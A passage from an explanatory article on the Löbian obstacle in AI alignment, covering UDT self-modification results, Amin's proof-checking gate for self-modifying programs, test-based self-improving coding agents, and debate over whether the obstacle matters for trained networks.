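5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so the condition about o′ tells it nothing new (*Knowledge of Decision Procedure*).

So some action that modifies nothing is at least as good as m.

The agent does not need to know what it will do at o′, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. However, step 3 replaces the reflection used in the logical argument with the assumption that the agent values an unknown choice as highly as if it knew which choice it was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The working notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax this assumption. If the agent undervalues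 its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better by at most ε. The incentive to self-modify disappears entirely only if the error tends to 0 as the agent learns, uniformly over all available modifications.

Steps 3 and 4 also require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues hope to justify this with a version of logical induction, but have only conjectured that a suitable theorem exists.

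### A fixed checker

Another approach is to check each change before it takes effect, so that an agent need not trust its successors in general. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a system in which a proposer suggests changes to a program, with supporting evidence, and a small trusted gate checks that evidence. Nobody has to trust the proposer, which can be a language model.

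In Amin's main example, the program is an interpreter that can change its own rule for applying functions. The gate accepts a change only with a proof, checked in Lean, that the new interpreter is a conservative extension, which adds behaviour while preserving the old. One accepted change lets a number act as multiplication by that number, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

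This avoids the obstacle because the gate checks the proof itself and never infers that a change is safe merely because a proof exists. The belief that the gate's logic is sound comes from the people who installed it.

The standard objection to checking each change separately is that it defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor, which is to have it make good choices that the agent cannot anticipate. If the original check must approve each of those choices, the agent has not really delegated anything. People who approve the first version would also like a general reason to trust the millionth, whose design they may not be able to understand.

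Defenders of the gate can reply that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a simple gate can check changes from a much cleverer proposer. The proposer can also choose changes that are easy to verify. If the gate is sound and stays in place, every version, including the millionth, satisfies the gate's policy. But the system cannot use this argument to justify a successor that acts on its own proofs without the gate, because the gate's logic cannot prove its own soundness.

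The reply therefore works as long as the gate stays in place and its policy covers what matters. "Preserves the old behaviour" is much easier to state formally than "safe". Amin also lets the system change a gate's policy, but only if a gate one level up approves. The question then becomes whether to trust the higher gate, and Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open problem.

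A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, suggested a related design in which an agent improves separate components as long as each keeps some fairly weak properties. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. The reviewer also proposed adding enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but said it does not solve the underlying problem that the best models of abstract reasoning cannot handle reasoning about themselves.

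### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code, replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with tests of each new version on programming problems. It keeps an archive of versions and builds new ones from them.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on coding benchmarks is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so they judge an agent by its descendants' scores instead. This improves the search for capable successors, but it does not show that those successors will keep any particular goal or restriction.

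Testing also can't easily establish the reliability that led Yudkowsky to ask for proofs. Being 95% confident that a version fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent tests without a failure. That result applies only to situations like those tested, and the remaining risk accumulates over many rewrites.

### Does the obstacle matter for trained systems?

Modern AI systems learn from data and act without first finding a proof, so the Löbian obstacle does not apply to them directly. Researchers disagree about whether it still matters for understanding them.

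One of the Open Philanthropy Project's advisers agreed with Paul Christiano's sceptical view. The adviser expected no such problem for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability as people do, from evidence such as their past record. A second adviser doubted that the problem was relevant to real agents, because they would probably use logic where it helps but not fundamentally work by proving theorems.

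*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on arbitrary assumptions about how likely different environments are and how far the agent can trust its memory. The book exempts pure mathematics. That exemption covers some proofs about successors, since what a given program does with a given input is a mathematical question, but whether a successor's actions are safe also depends on the world.

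MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It defended the work because formal proof seemed the best available model of how an agent could reason abstractly about a smarter agent. Soares agreed with most of the first adviser's assessment, including that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not run into similar problems. But he argued that a heuristic that approximates a method that fails will probably not work well either, and that self-referential constructions also affect systems not based on logic.

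The self-trust of logical inductors supports the adviser's expectation about probabilities. *Understanding Trust* also gives Soares some support, because its agents use no proofs but still need a strong assumption about their own later choices. Neither result describes a trained network, and Demski and colleagues say that such theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two other questions: how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of advanced AI comes first. So far, the evidence supports those who doubt that research can change this, since the most capable systems today are trained networks whose reasoning nobody understands in a principled way.
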